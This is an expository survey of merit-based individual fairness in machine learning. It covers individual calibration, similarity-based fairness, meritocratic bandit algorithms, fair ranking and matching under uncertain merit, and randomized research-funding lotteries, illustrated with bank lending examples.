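# Merit-based individual fairness: judging a model by each person's true probability

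## What does it mean for a model to give each person the right probability?

Under merit-based individual fairness, a predictive model is fair when the probability it gives each person equals that person's true probability of the outcome. Predictive models are statistical programs that banks, courts, employers and hospitals use to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, commit another offence, do well in a job or survive an illness. This definition is meant to protect each individual, whereas most other definitions of fairness in machine learning compare groups. They require, for instance, that a model approve men and women at the same rate, or make errors equally often for each. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that such group definitions protect only the "average" member of a group.

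Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank has records of her income, debts, years in her present job and missed payments. These are her features, x. Some years later she will have repaid (Y = 1) or defaulted (Y = 0), and this outcome is her label. The bank has used past customers' features and labels to build a model that turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates her chance of repaying. The bank decides separately how to use the score. For example, it might lend to everyone who scores above 0.75.

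Her true probability is

p\*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of repayment given everything on record about her. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, use p\* as the benchmark for judging a predictor, and their example is also a borrower, this time with a mortgage. However much the lender knows, they say, it should no more expect certainty about repayment than about rain on a particular day a year from now. So p\* will usually lie somewhere between 0 and 1. The merit-based view takes this number as the applicant's merit, at least so far as lending goes.

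Some related rules concern whom to select rather than what score to give. Meritocratic fairness forbids giving a less qualified person a better chance of being selected than a more qualified one. Under the rule in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017), each candidate's chance of being selected equals their probability of being the best.

### From calibration on average to calibration for each person

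The usual test of a probability score is calibration. A score is calibrated if, for every value v,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v.

Of the people who score 0.8, in other words, 80 per cent repay. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, remark that calibration by itself is not a fairness concept at all, only a way of judging predicted probabilities. It turns into one when we ask for it separately within each of a few named groups:

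P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, A = a) = v,

where A might be gender. This is group calibration, and its point is that a 0.8 should mean the same thing on a man's file as on a woman's. Without it, as Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, observe, a bank could overstate the credit risk of one gender and still have scores that come out right on average.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) places these definitions on one scale, according to what A contains. With nothing in A we have ordinary calibration, and with gender in A we have group calibration. At the far end A is X itself, the whole record. Once we fix the whole record we have fixed the score as well, so the condition shrinks to

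f(x) = p\*(x) for every x.

This is individual calibration in its exact form. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, give the merit-based view its plainest statement in these terms. A model on its own decides nothing and so cannot be unfair, they argue, but a decision that depends on a score becomes unfair when the score differs from the person's true probability. (Where an attribute such as ethnicity has legal protection, they replace the real probability with the one the person would have in a world where that attribute had no effect.)

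Nobody expects exact equality in practice. Bothmann and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε, and Zhao and colleagues also allow a small share δ of people to fall outside it. Zhao and colleagues work with numerical outcomes and whole predicted distributions. For a yes-or-no label the counterpart of their definition is

P( |f(X) − p\*(X)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at most one applicant in a hundred has a score more than five percentage points from their true probability. This standard is mostly strict, but it doesn't limit which applicants can have these larger errors, so in principle they could all belong to the same small minority.

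### A pool of one hundred applicants

A model's scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every applicant. Take 100 applicants, 50 with p\* = 0.9 and 50 with p\* = 0.3, and suppose that the bank can tell the two halves apart by their records of missed payments. We expect 45 of the stronger half and 15 of the weaker half to repay, or 60 in all, give or take about four by chance. If the model scores everyone 0.6, its scores are calibrated on average because about 60 per cent of the applicants repay. But the score is 0.3 too low for each of the stronger applicants and 0.3 too high for each of the weaker ones. A bank that lends only above 0.75 will turn away all 50 of the stronger applicants, about 45 of whom would have repaid.

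Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre as a way to discriminate while passing the calibration test. If a model gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability, its scores are perfectly calibrated over the group, but the group's qualified members get scores below their true probabilities.

Ordinary calibration is easy to confuse with individual calibration. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in their Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain a calibrated classifier as one whose predicted probability is correct for all individuals, which describes individual calibration. The model that predicts 0.6 for everyone is calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though its prediction is not correct for anyone.

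Group calibration can reduce the average error while making some people's scores less accurate. Suppose 50 of the applicants are women, 40 of them from the stronger half, and 50 are men, 10 of them from the stronger half. The repayment rate is then 0.78 for the women and 0.42 for the men. A score of 0.6 for everyone fails group calibration, but a score of 0.78 for each woman and 0.42 for each man passes. The average error falls from 0.3 to about 0.19. However, the ten men with a true probability of 0.9 are worse off, because their score drops from 0.6 to 0.42, the average for all the men.

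If the bank deletes its records of missed payments, and nothing else on file separates the two halves, then P(Y = 1 | X = x) is 0.6 for all hundred applicants and the flat score is exactly right, even though the applicants have not changed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would accept this result, because they define the true probability relative to the information the algorithm has. Bothmann and colleagues would reject it, because they measure the score against a probability that belongs to the person. They regard p\*(x) as a coarse substitute for that probability, and think using it already wrongs almost everyone whose own probability differs from the average of those with the same features.

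### Why a default does not refute a score of 0.9

Suppose the bank gives one of the stronger applicants her correct score of 0.9, and she defaults. Her default is consistent with that score, because a 0.9 probability of repaying means a one in ten chance of default, and we should expect about five defaults among the 50 stronger applicants. One person's outcome can prove a score wrong only if the score is exactly 0 or 1.

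The default is still evidence. An applicant with p\* = 0.3 is seven times as likely to default as one with p\* = 0.9, and we expect 35 of the 40 defaults in the whole pool to come from the half with p\* = 0.3. If we knew nothing else about a defaulter, we would think it very likely that she came from that half. But the other five defaulters had a true probability of 0.9, so 0.9 was the right score for them. We need many people with the same score to show that some of the scores are wrong. If 20 of the 50 applicants at 0.9 defaulted, chance would be a very poor explanation, though we still could not tell whose scores were wrong.

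Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use weather forecasts as an example. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80 per cent chance of rain in one city and a 20 per cent chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but got a much worse forecast. The forecaster could reply that nobody could have told her sunny days from her rainy ones a year ahead. A borrower who repays after a score of 0.3 can make the same complaint, and the same answer may apply, but only if nothing on file set him apart. For any set of people who do better than predicted, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether they were lucky or the learning algorithm missed a pattern it could have found. Their proposal, multicalibration, requires predictions to be approximately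 calibrated on every set in a large collection of overlapping sets of people.

### Treating similar people similarly

The phrase "individual fairness" usually refers to a different rule. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They suppose that we have a measure d(x, x′) of how different two people are for the task at hand, and they require that the treatment of the two differ by no more than that. Their classifier may be random, so "treatment" means a person's chances of each outcome. For scores, the version in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) is simpler to read:

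|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people.

What the rule requires depends on d, which it does not specify. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to express "ground truth", or failing that, the best approximation that society can agree on, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing it in public. They concede that obtaining such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework. Chouldechova and Roth say that defining the measure already requires solving a non-trivial problem in fairness. Procaccia and de Raaij mention the idea of asking people at random how alike two individuals seem to them, and learning the measure from the answers.

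True probabilities would fill the gap at once. Set

d(x, x′) = |p\*(x) − p\*(x′)|.

Two applicants with p\* = 0.9 are then at distance zero and must have the same score, even if one is a nurse who rents in the city and the other a farmer who owns land. Applicants at 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.6 apart, so their scores may differ by up to 0.6. If f = p\*, the scores of any two applicants differ by exactly the maximum allowed. Measuring distance by p\* is in the spirit of the original proposal, which offers similar credit worthiness as one example of a measure, but the rule doesn't require it. Dwork and colleagues also allow deliberately adjusted measures, and cite college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

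Even when p\* supplies the distances, the similarity rule requires much less than individual calibration. It limits how far apart two people's scores may be but doesn't determine what those scores are. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everybody the same always satisfies the rule. So does f = 1 − p\*, which gives the stronger half of the pool 0.1 and the weaker half 0.7, because reversing the scale preserves every distance. Dwork and colleagues never meant the rule to work alone, and they have the lender choose whichever scores best serve its own interests within the rule's limits. A bank that wants its money back has little reason to choose 1 − p\*, but then the bank's interest makes the scores accurate, since the fairness rule permits either choice.

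### Equal treatment of equals can still be wrong

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, comes closer to the merit-based view. Since nobody knows the correct distance between people's features, he looks only at their true distributions of the label. "Absolute individual fairness" requires that two people with equal true distributions receive equal predictions. In an earlier draft Räz puts it in terms of credit: the same probability of default, the same predicted probability of default. For a yes-or-no label this comes to

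if p\*(x) = p\*(x′), then f(x) = f(x′).

Räz proves that this is a special case of the similarity rule, in which the distance is zero between people whose true distributions match and one between all others. This special case allows the score to be any function of p\*. Individual calibration allows only the function that leaves p\* unchanged.

Here is how several ways of scoring the hundred applicants fare, where the similarity rule takes its distances from p\*.

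| Scores | Calibrated over the pool | Similarity rule | Equal scores for equals | Individually calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to the stronger half, 0.3 to the weaker | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 to everyone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.3 to the stronger half, 0.9 to the weaker | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1 to the stronger half, 0 to the weaker | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.9 to 25 of the stronger half, 0.5 to the other 75 | yes | no | no | no |

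In the last row, the scores are calibrated even though 25 strong applicants get the scores they deserve and 25 others with the same prospects do not. Absolute individual fairness rules this out. It cannot rule out a score that is wrong in the same way for everyone with the same p\*, as in the three rows above.

Räz's criterion applies only to people whose true distributions coincide, and he also worries that there may be hardly any such people if the records are detailed enough. If no two applicants share a p\*, every scoring meets the criterion. More detailed records therefore make his criterion easier to meet, while individual calibration stays just as demanding.

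Equal treatment becomes correct treatment if the model is also calibrated and gives different scores to people with different true probabilities. Each score then belongs to exactly one value of p\*, and calibration forces the score to equal that value. Equal treatment and calibration alone are not enough, since the flat score of 0.6 satisfies both.

### What the view has to assume

The merit-based view needs three assumptions: that one person has a true probability, that the label records merit, and that data can reveal p\*.

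A borrower repays or defaults on a particular loan only once, so it is not obvious what a 0.9 probability of repayment describes. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a natural reading: the share of people of the same type who repay. This works when there are only a few broad types. When the file holds a borrower's online transactions and browsing history, no two borrowers are of the same type, so there is no group in which to measure a share. We could instead imagine that nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome, but those probabilities might all be 0 or 1, and we could never find out from observed outcomes. If so, some of the hundred applicants were always going to repay and the rest were always going to default, and "0.9" describes how much the bank knows.

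Merit-based fairness separately assumes that the label records merit, and this assumption can fail even if every p\* exists and the model has it exactly right. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but as Chouldechova and Roth note, the data show who was arrested, and there is reason to think that arrests, especially for drug crimes, are skewed toward minorities whom the police watch more closely. A perfect model of that label would predict arrests rather than new crimes. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the unobservable qualities that matter for a prediction from the data that stand in for them, and shows that different fairness mechanisms need different assumptions about how the two are related. Even repayment, which looks like a cleaner label than arrest, may not record merit, since a borrower may default because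 the bank charged her a higher rate, which probably has little to do with her merit.

The data don't contain p\*, so the bank has to infer the probabilities from its records of repayments and defaults. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on checking such probabilities when outcomes are numerical and features are so fine that no exact record is ever likely to recur. In that setting, no test on a finite data set can reliably certify that an ordinary, non-random forecaster is individually calibrated, unless one assumes something more about how features and outcomes are related. In the pool of a hundred, the bank can check its scores reasonably well because fifty people share each record. Where every record is unique, it has only one outcome from which to judge each probability.

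## How should people be selected while their merit is uncertain?

A bank has to choose its borrowers before it knows anyone's true probability of repaying, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Merit first appeared in the formal literature on fairness as a rule for choosing people in this situation, rather than a standard for scoring them.

The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each round, a decision maker picks one of k options, or arms, and sees a random reward from that arm only. To do well in the long run, it has to explore arms that may turn out badly as well as exploit those that have given the best rewards so far. When the arms are people, some of them bear the burden of this exploration. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of prisoners, where we see whether a prisoner reoffends only if we release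 him. They ask whether the burden of what the decision maker learns falls more heavily on some groups than on others.

### Never favour the weaker candidate

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed the first merit-based rule for this setting. Suppose a bank sorts its applicants into k classes and can see no difference between members of the same class. In each round one applicant from each class asks for the only loan available. Let μ_i be the repayment rate of class i, which the bank doesn't know, and let π_i(t) be the chance that the bank's algorithm picks class i in round t. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of classes,

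π_i(t) > π_j(t) only if μ_i > μ_j.

A better chance of a loan must go with strictly higher merit, and classes of equal merit must have equal chances. The rule doesn't require the bank to favour anyone. A bank that drew lots among all k classes for ever would satisfy it, at great expense. So Joseph and colleagues also measure an algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best class:

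Regret(T) = T · max μ_i − (expected total reward over T rounds).

Fairness and profit conflict here because the bank has to learn the repayment rates. If it knew them, it would lend to the class with the highest rate every time, and the rule allows this. But the rule concerns the true rates μ_i and applies from the first round, before the bank has learned them.

Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps an estimate of each class's repayment rate and a confidence interval around it. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, each contains its class's true rate in every round. Two classes are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round, the algorithm finds the class whose interval has the highest upper end, picks with equal probability from that class and all those chained to it, and updates the interval of the class it picked.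 Once a class drops out of this chain, the algorithm never picks it again.

Suppose four classes have the intervals 0.73–0.87, 0.64–0.76, 0.55–0.65 and 0.30–0.50. The first overlaps the second and the second overlaps the third, so these three classes each have a one in three chance of the loan, and the fourth has none. The bank can be confident that the first class is better than the third, because the third's whole interval lies below the first's. But the second might be exactly as good as the first or the third, and since the bank can't rule out either tie, it has to give all three the same chance.

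This caution is expensive. The regret of FairBandits is

R(T) = O( √( k³ T ln(Tk/δ) ) ).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average loss per round is about √(k³/T), where k is the number of classes and T is the number of rounds. The bound is therefore uninformative until T exceeds k³, which is a thousand rounds for ten classes and a million for a hundred. Ordinary bandit algorithms, which have no fairness constraint, begin to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k.

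No fair algorithm can guarantee to start favouring better classes in fewer than about k³ rounds, where k is the number of classes. To prove this, Joseph and colleagues construct classes whose possible repayment rates are spaced 1/(3k) apart, and a coin toss decides which of two neighbouring values each class takes. Neighbouring classes then have the same rate with probability one quarter, so the algorithm must give every class the same chance until it can tell which value some class has. That takes on the order of k² observations of the class. Each class is chosen only about once in k rounds, so collecting that many observations takes about k³ rounds. The same result holds under the weaker rule that only classes with exactly equal rates must have equal chances.

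### How much the linear model contributes

When applicants are grouped into a handful of classes, the algorithm doesn't have to model how features relate to repayment. But then an applicant's merit is just the average of her class. To judge her by her own record x of d features, the bank has to learn a function f(x) that gives the expected reward, and it may never see the same record twice.

Joseph and colleagues show that choosing fairly in this setting is about as hard as "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK algorithm receives records one at a time. For each record, it must return either a prediction within ε of the truth or "I don't know", and it may return "I don't know" only a limited number of times. A bank can build a fair lender from such algorithms by running one for each group of applicants. Whenever any of them returns "I don't know", the bank picks at random from everybody.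 Otherwise, it chains the predictions as before. A fair algorithm with low regret can also be converted into a KWIK algorithm. It must eventually stop picking at random, and it may do so only once it has learned the merits accurately, so an observer can infer accurate predictions from its choices.

Fair learning is therefore feasible only for some kinds of f. Suppose f is linear, a weighted sum of the features, with weights β that the bank doesn't know:

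f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

Each repayment then gives information about every later applicant with the same weights, and there are only d weights to learn. The number of "I don't know" outputs grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, which is large but manageable.

Suppose instead that an applicant repays exactly when she meets every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Without a fairness rule, an algorithm can start by treating all d conditions as possibly necessary, drop those that prove irrelevant, and keep its total regret to the order of k²d. But while it is learning, it passes over good applicants who fail a condition that doesn't matter. A fair algorithm is not allowed to do that, and in the worst case its regret grows exponentially with d. In the worst case, a KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" 2^d − 1 times, which is over a million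 for twenty yes-or-no features.

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, rely on the linear model even more heavily. They do away with groups and let up to k people apply in each round, all with the same weights β. The algorithm may then pick one person, a fixed number, or everyone it expects to be worthwhile. When it picks one per round, its regret is

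R(T) = Õ( d k √T ),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With ten features and ten applicants, this bound begins to say something after about ten thousand rounds. If ten groups each have their own weights, the figure rises to about a million, and under the analysis in the earlier paper it was about a billion. So much of the improvement comes from assuming that one set of weights fits everybody.

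Joseph and colleagues see no clear way to tolerate a few unfair rounds without allowing discrimination against a correspondingly small population.

Even under the linear model, a fair algorithm may never learn to favour the best candidate when candidates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If the possible choices fill a solid shape such as a square, the best one lies at a corner. The algorithm draws at random from the whole shape until the best-looking corner's confidence interval lies entirely above the runner-up's, and then picks that corner. Its regret depends on the gap in reward between the two best corners, and Joseph and colleagues prove that some such dependence is unavoidable. A circle has no corners, and every point on it has neighbours that no amount of data can separate from it. Possible ties therefore link all the points on the circle, so a fair algorithm must choose uniformly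 at random for ever.

All these guarantees assume that an accurate mapping from features to true quality exists and has the form the algorithm expects. If f is not linear, the confidence intervals can exclude an applicant's true quality, and the algorithm may then confidently prefer the weaker applicant. Chouldechova and Roth concluded in 2018 that meritocratic fairness seems to need strong assumptions about the functional form linking features to labels before it can be used, and that it remained unclear whether individual notions of fairness could be made practical at all. Roth had helped develop the approach as a co-author of both bandit papers.

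### Merit as rank within one's own field

One response is to do without a model of features and change what merit means. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, imagine a university department with three posts open to any subfield. Citation counts and letters of recommendation differ so much between subfields that the department can't compare candidates directly. It can, however, ask how good each one is by the standards of her own subfield. They define a candidate's merit as

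F_j(x) = the share of population j that scores below x.

The department doesn't know this number either, because it sees only this year's applicants. The best applicant in one subfield might be mediocre in a normal year.

Kearns and colleagues distinguish three promises that the department could make.

- *Ex post*: nobody gets a post ahead of a better candidate who goes without.
- *Ex interim*: given the people who actually applied, a better candidate has at least as good a chance as a worse one.
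- *Ex ante*: the same comparison of chances, but averaged over all the applicant pools that might have turned up.

The department can't keep the first promise from a sample, because it would have to pick exactly the right people every time. The third is easy to keep when each subfield has the same number of applicants, because taking those with the highest observed ranks is enough. The second resembles the rule for bandits, and keeping it exactly may force the department to choose almost at random from a large part of the pool. A relaxed version therefore allows a weaker candidate's chance to exceed a stronger one's by a factor of up to e^ε. The algorithm for this version adjusts each observed rank for its uncertainty, adds random noise and takes the top k. Its regret shrinks roughly as √k/m as the number m of applicants from each subfield grows.

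In a simulation with populations of 100 and 50, 15 places and ε = 10, no candidate was more than 1.56 times as likely to be chosen as a better one. The theorem guarantees only that this ratio is at most e^10, or about 22,000, which is a very weak limit for cases of this size. The regret was still about 0.20, so the people chosen were on average about 20 percentile points below the best available. Choosing the candidates with the highest observed ranks had lower regret, but it missed the true top 15 in about 87 per cent of trials.

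The method needs no assumption about how scores are distributed, because ranks within any continuous distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rival method that assumed a bell curve for both populations chose almost nobody from the first when the second population's scores were in fact spread evenly over a wide range. But the rank-based method's definition of merit assumes that the top five per cent of one field are exactly as good as the top five per cent of any other. A university might want that as a policy. If a bank's groups repay at different rates, however, the rule would treat people of equal rank as equals even though their true probabilities of repaying differ.

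### Chances that match the odds of being best

The bandit rule compares averages only. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* makes two complaints about this. A group that is better by a hair may win every time, and a group that is far better may get no more than an equal chance. The paper's example has two arms. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.8. Meritocratic fairness permits the decision maker to choose the first arm every time. Calibrated fairness requires

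π(i) = P(arm i pays the most in this round),

and therefore a split of 60 to 40. The decision maker's average reward falls from 1 to 0.92.

"Calibrated" here describes chances of selection, not scores. An arm with a 0.4 probability of giving the highest reward gets 40 per cent of the selections. A bank that always lends to the applicant with the highest score therefore breaks the rule, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated.

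To see how much the two rules differ, take one loan and two applicants, with true probabilities of repaying of 0.9 and 0.3, both of which the bank knows. The first would repay and the second default with probability 0.63. The reverse happens with probability 0.03, and in the remaining 0.34 they do equally well, so a coin toss settles the matter. Calibrated fairness gives the first applicant 80 per cent of the chances and the second 20. In general the first applicant's chance is

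1/2 + (p − q)/2,

where p and q are the two probabilities. If merit is p\*, giving the weaker applicant one loan in five looks like a plain mistake. The bank already knows everything about merit that there is to know, and meritocratic fairness lets it lend to the first applicant every time. The calibrated rule makes sense only if merit is the outcome itself, which nobody knows yet.

The case for it is stronger in the paper's own setting, where an arm is a group and each round brings a new member of that group, because some of the randomness in the reward then reflects differences between people. In the first example, the candidate from the second group is the better one 40 per cent of the time, and an employer who always hires from the first group rejects all of these people because of their group's average.

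While it is still learning, an algorithm can't match these chances exactly. The paper therefore adds up the shortfalls, and calls the total fairness regret:

R_f(T) = Σ_t E[ Σ_i max( P\*(i) − π_i(t), 0 ) ],

where P\*(i) is the true probability that arm i pays the most. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the paper gives an algorithm that starts with a spell of equal chances and then uses a form of Thompson sampling, in which it draws a possible reward for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. Its fairness regret is at most Õ((kT)^(2/3)). For ten arms and a million rounds that averages about 0.05 per round, again without constants and logarithms. So the bound begins to mean something after about k² rounds rather than k³, but the comparison is loose, because one bound counts misplaced chances and the other lost reward. The guarantee is also of a weaker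 kind. It lets an algorithm be unfair while it learns, provided the total grows slowly, whereas FairBandits must be fair in every round. And it assumes that each arm's rewards follow one fixed distribution, with no individual record to distinguish one candidate from the next.

### Merit as a probability distribution

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, start from what the decision maker believes about people's merit given the evidence. Suppose two job applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. This is weak evidence that the first is better, and an employer who always ranks her first treats it as conclusive. Their axiom requires that if A's merit is at least equal to B's with probability ρ, then A must fare at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. They don't prove the axiom, and justify it only by saying that it captures an inherent sense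 of fairness.

Formally, the employer's evidence produces a joint distribution Γ over everyone's merits, the posterior. A random way of ranking people is φ-fair if, for every person x and every k,

P(x is in the top k of the ranking) ≥ φ · P_Γ(x is among the k best).

The parameter φ runs from 0, which places no fairness constraint on the employer, to 1, which requires full fairness. The employer can be fully fair by drawing a set of merits from Γ and ranking people by the drawn merits. If there is only one position to fill, this is calibrated fairness with the employer's beliefs in place of the true distributions.

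In their three-candidate example, a has a known merit of 1, while b and c each have merit 1 or 0 with equal probability. An employer that will hire two of them and wants the highest total merit should always hire a and toss a coin to choose between b and c. Suppose it also tosses a coin to decide which hire to rank first, and that ties in merit are broken at random.

| Candidate | Probability of being best | Chance of ranking first | Probability of being in the best two | Chance of being hired |
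|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 14/24 | 12/24 | 22/24 | 24/24 |
| b or c | 5/24 | 6/24 | 13/24 | 12/24 |

The worst shortfall is in a's chance of first place, which is 12/14 of what it should be, so the policy is φ-fair for φ up to 6/7. If the employer instead puts a first 14 times in 24, φ rises to 12/13 and the expected merit of the two hires stays at 1.5, because a still always gets a job. Full fairness lowers it to about 1.46, because the employer must leave a out twice in every 24 rankings to reflect the chance that b and c are both as good as she is. For any φ in between, Singh and colleagues use a linear program to find the best policy for the employer.

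The definition uses only the order of people's merits, so it can undervalue a small chance of exceptional merit. Suppose a researcher has a one per cent chance of producing something a thousand times as valuable as a colleague's reliable work, and otherwise produces nothing. Her expected merit is ten times her colleague's, but a fully fair funder may choose her only one time in a hundred. Singh and colleagues answer that a funder who cares about breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of a breakthrough. This removes the problem, but the rule leaves the definition of merit open, and the result can depend heavily on it. For the bank with applicants at 0.9 and 0.3, full fairness gives the second applicant one loan in five if merit is defined as repaying, but none if it is defined as the probability of repaying.

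Full fairness can greatly lower the expected merit of the person selected when the decision maker knows much less about one group than another. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that knows which majority candidate has merit 1. It also knows that one of n minority candidates is very slightly better and the rest have merit 0, but it can't tell which is the better one. To maximize expected merit, the portal would recommend the majority candidate. To be fully fair, it must recommend each minority candidate with probability 1/n, because one of them is certainly the best. With fifty minority candidates, the expected merit of its choice drops from 1 to about 0.02. Singh and colleagues count this in the rule's favour because it gives the portal a strong reason to find out more about minority candidates, who would otherwise bear nearly all the harm from its ignorance. They leave open whether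 the incentive exists in general. An employer with no means of finding out more would just make worse appointments.

They also tested whether fair rankings were less useful in practice, at KDD 2020, an online data-mining conference. The 923 participants who signed up for a personal ranking of the conference papers were randomly assigned to two groups. The ordinary group's rankings ordered papers by estimated relevance. For the fair group, the system drew each paper's relevance from a distribution around the estimate and ranked papers by the drawn values. The system was used by 213 people in the ordinary group and 248 in the fair group. The fair rankings roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages on average, with five papers per page.

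Other measures of engagement were mixed. Users of the fair rankings read fewer abstracts (2.7 each against 3.7) and added fewer papers to their calendars (0.85 against 1.44), but saved more bookmarks (0.61 against 0.32). None of these differences was statistically significant. But with so few users, the test could easily have missed a real loss, and a 28 per cent drop in abstracts read would matter to anyone running such a service. The loss was small in an earlier simulation with film ratings, where full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most two per cent under the most extreme settings.

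Neither test shows that Γ was right. For the conference, Singh and colleagues reasoned that every paper must interest somebody because reviewers had accepted it. They therefore widened each paper's distribution until at least one user had a reasonable chance of finding it highly relevant. That is sensible for vetted papers, but a bank can't assume that every applicant is a good risk for some loan.

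They accept that their approach moves the hard moral choices into the merit distribution Γ, and say those choices belong there. An admissions officer may suspect that wealthy applicants owe part of their test scores to tutors. She should write down what a given score and family income imply about merit, so that others can dispute it, rather than deduct some number of points. This is a good argument for openness, but openness doesn't make Γ correct, and if Γ is biased against a group, every ranking that is fair according to Γ is biased against that group too.

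### When candidates want different things

Ranking candidates assumes that they all want the highest place, but doctors applying to hospitals want different posts. *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* (Devic, Kempe and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to people with different preferences. It starts with the case in which all merits are known. A matching is then fair if no candidate prefers another post to her own and has more merit for it than the person who got it. Economists call such a matching stable. The Gale–Shapley procedure finds one by having candidates apply for posts in order of preference, while each post provisionally keeps its best applicant so far. Every candidate ends up with the best post she could have in any stable matching.

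When merits are uncertain, Devic and colleagues hold that nobody should do worse because of the decision maker's ignorance. For every person x and every k they require

P(x gets one of her top k choices) ≥ φ · ℓ(x, k),

where ℓ(x, k) is the probability that she would get one of those choices if someone drew the merits from Γ, revealed them and ran Gale–Shapley. Suppose two equally promising candidates apply for two jobs. If both want the first job, each should get it half the time. If each wants a different job, Gale–Shapley always gives both their first choice, whatever their merits, so full fairness requires exactly that. A rule that only asks for similar people to have similar chances would also accept a coin toss, which leaves both with the wrong job half the time.

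This extension requires even more knowledge about merit. A person's merit may differ from post to post, so matching a hundred doctors with a hundred posts takes a joint distribution over ten thousand merits, which Devic and colleagues assume is known. They show that small errors in estimating ℓ by sampling from Γ only slightly harm fairness and the decision maker's interests. Singh, Kempe and Joachims had claimed a similar result for rankings, but Devic and colleagues, who include Kempe, report a mistake in its proof that appears to be unfixable. Their own proof also applies to rankings, but it covers only sampling errors, not errors in Γ itself.

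### Lotteries without probabilities

Some decision makers have no probability distribution they trust. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, consider agencies that fund research. Reviewers' scores are erratic, nobody observes a proposal's true quality, and statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice. They also prove that when a funder does have a full probability model, some fixed choice gives at least as much expected utility as any lottery, so the funder needs another reason to draw lots. Singh, Kempe and Joachims use lotteries to be fair to the candidates, while Goldberg and colleagues use them to protect against the worst case when probabilities are missing.

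Many funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started using them in 2013, and the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have also drawn lots among proposals above a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation puts an interval around each proposal's estimated quality and sets its funding line at the estimate for the lowest-ranked proposal it could afford. It funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it, and holds a lottery among those whose intervals contain the line.

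Goldberg and colleagues also work with intervals, but use them only to compare proposals. If two intervals overlap, either proposal may be better. If one interval lies wholly above the other, its proposal is treated as better. Their method, MERIT, considers every ranking consistent with the intervals and chooses the lottery that maximises the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable ranking. It also never rejects a proposal whose interval lies wholly above a funded proposal's interval.

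Suppose three proposals compete for one grant. Their intervals are 7–9, 5–7.5 and 3–5.5, and each proposal's estimate is the midpoint of its interval. The rules then give the proposals the following chances of being funded.

| Rule | Proposal A (7–9) | Proposal B (5–7.5) | Proposal C (3–5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances along the chain, as in FairBandits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lottery among all intervals that reach 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
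| Swiss rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MERIT | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Either A or B may be the best proposal, but C can't be, because A is certainly better than C. Yet the threshold lottery may fund C ahead of A. The Swiss rule always funds A, so it picks wrongly whenever B is the best. MERIT has an even chance of funding the best proposal, whether that is A or B. But under the bandit rule of Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, MERIT's lottery would be unfair to C, since C's interval overlaps B's and the two might be equally good. MERIT protects the funder's result rather than the applicants' claims to fair treatment, although both often favor the same choice.

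In tests on data from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, MERIT did about as well on average as existing methods under a standard model of reviewers' errors, and much better in the worst case. The average-case result is more informative, because MERIT optimises for the worst case.

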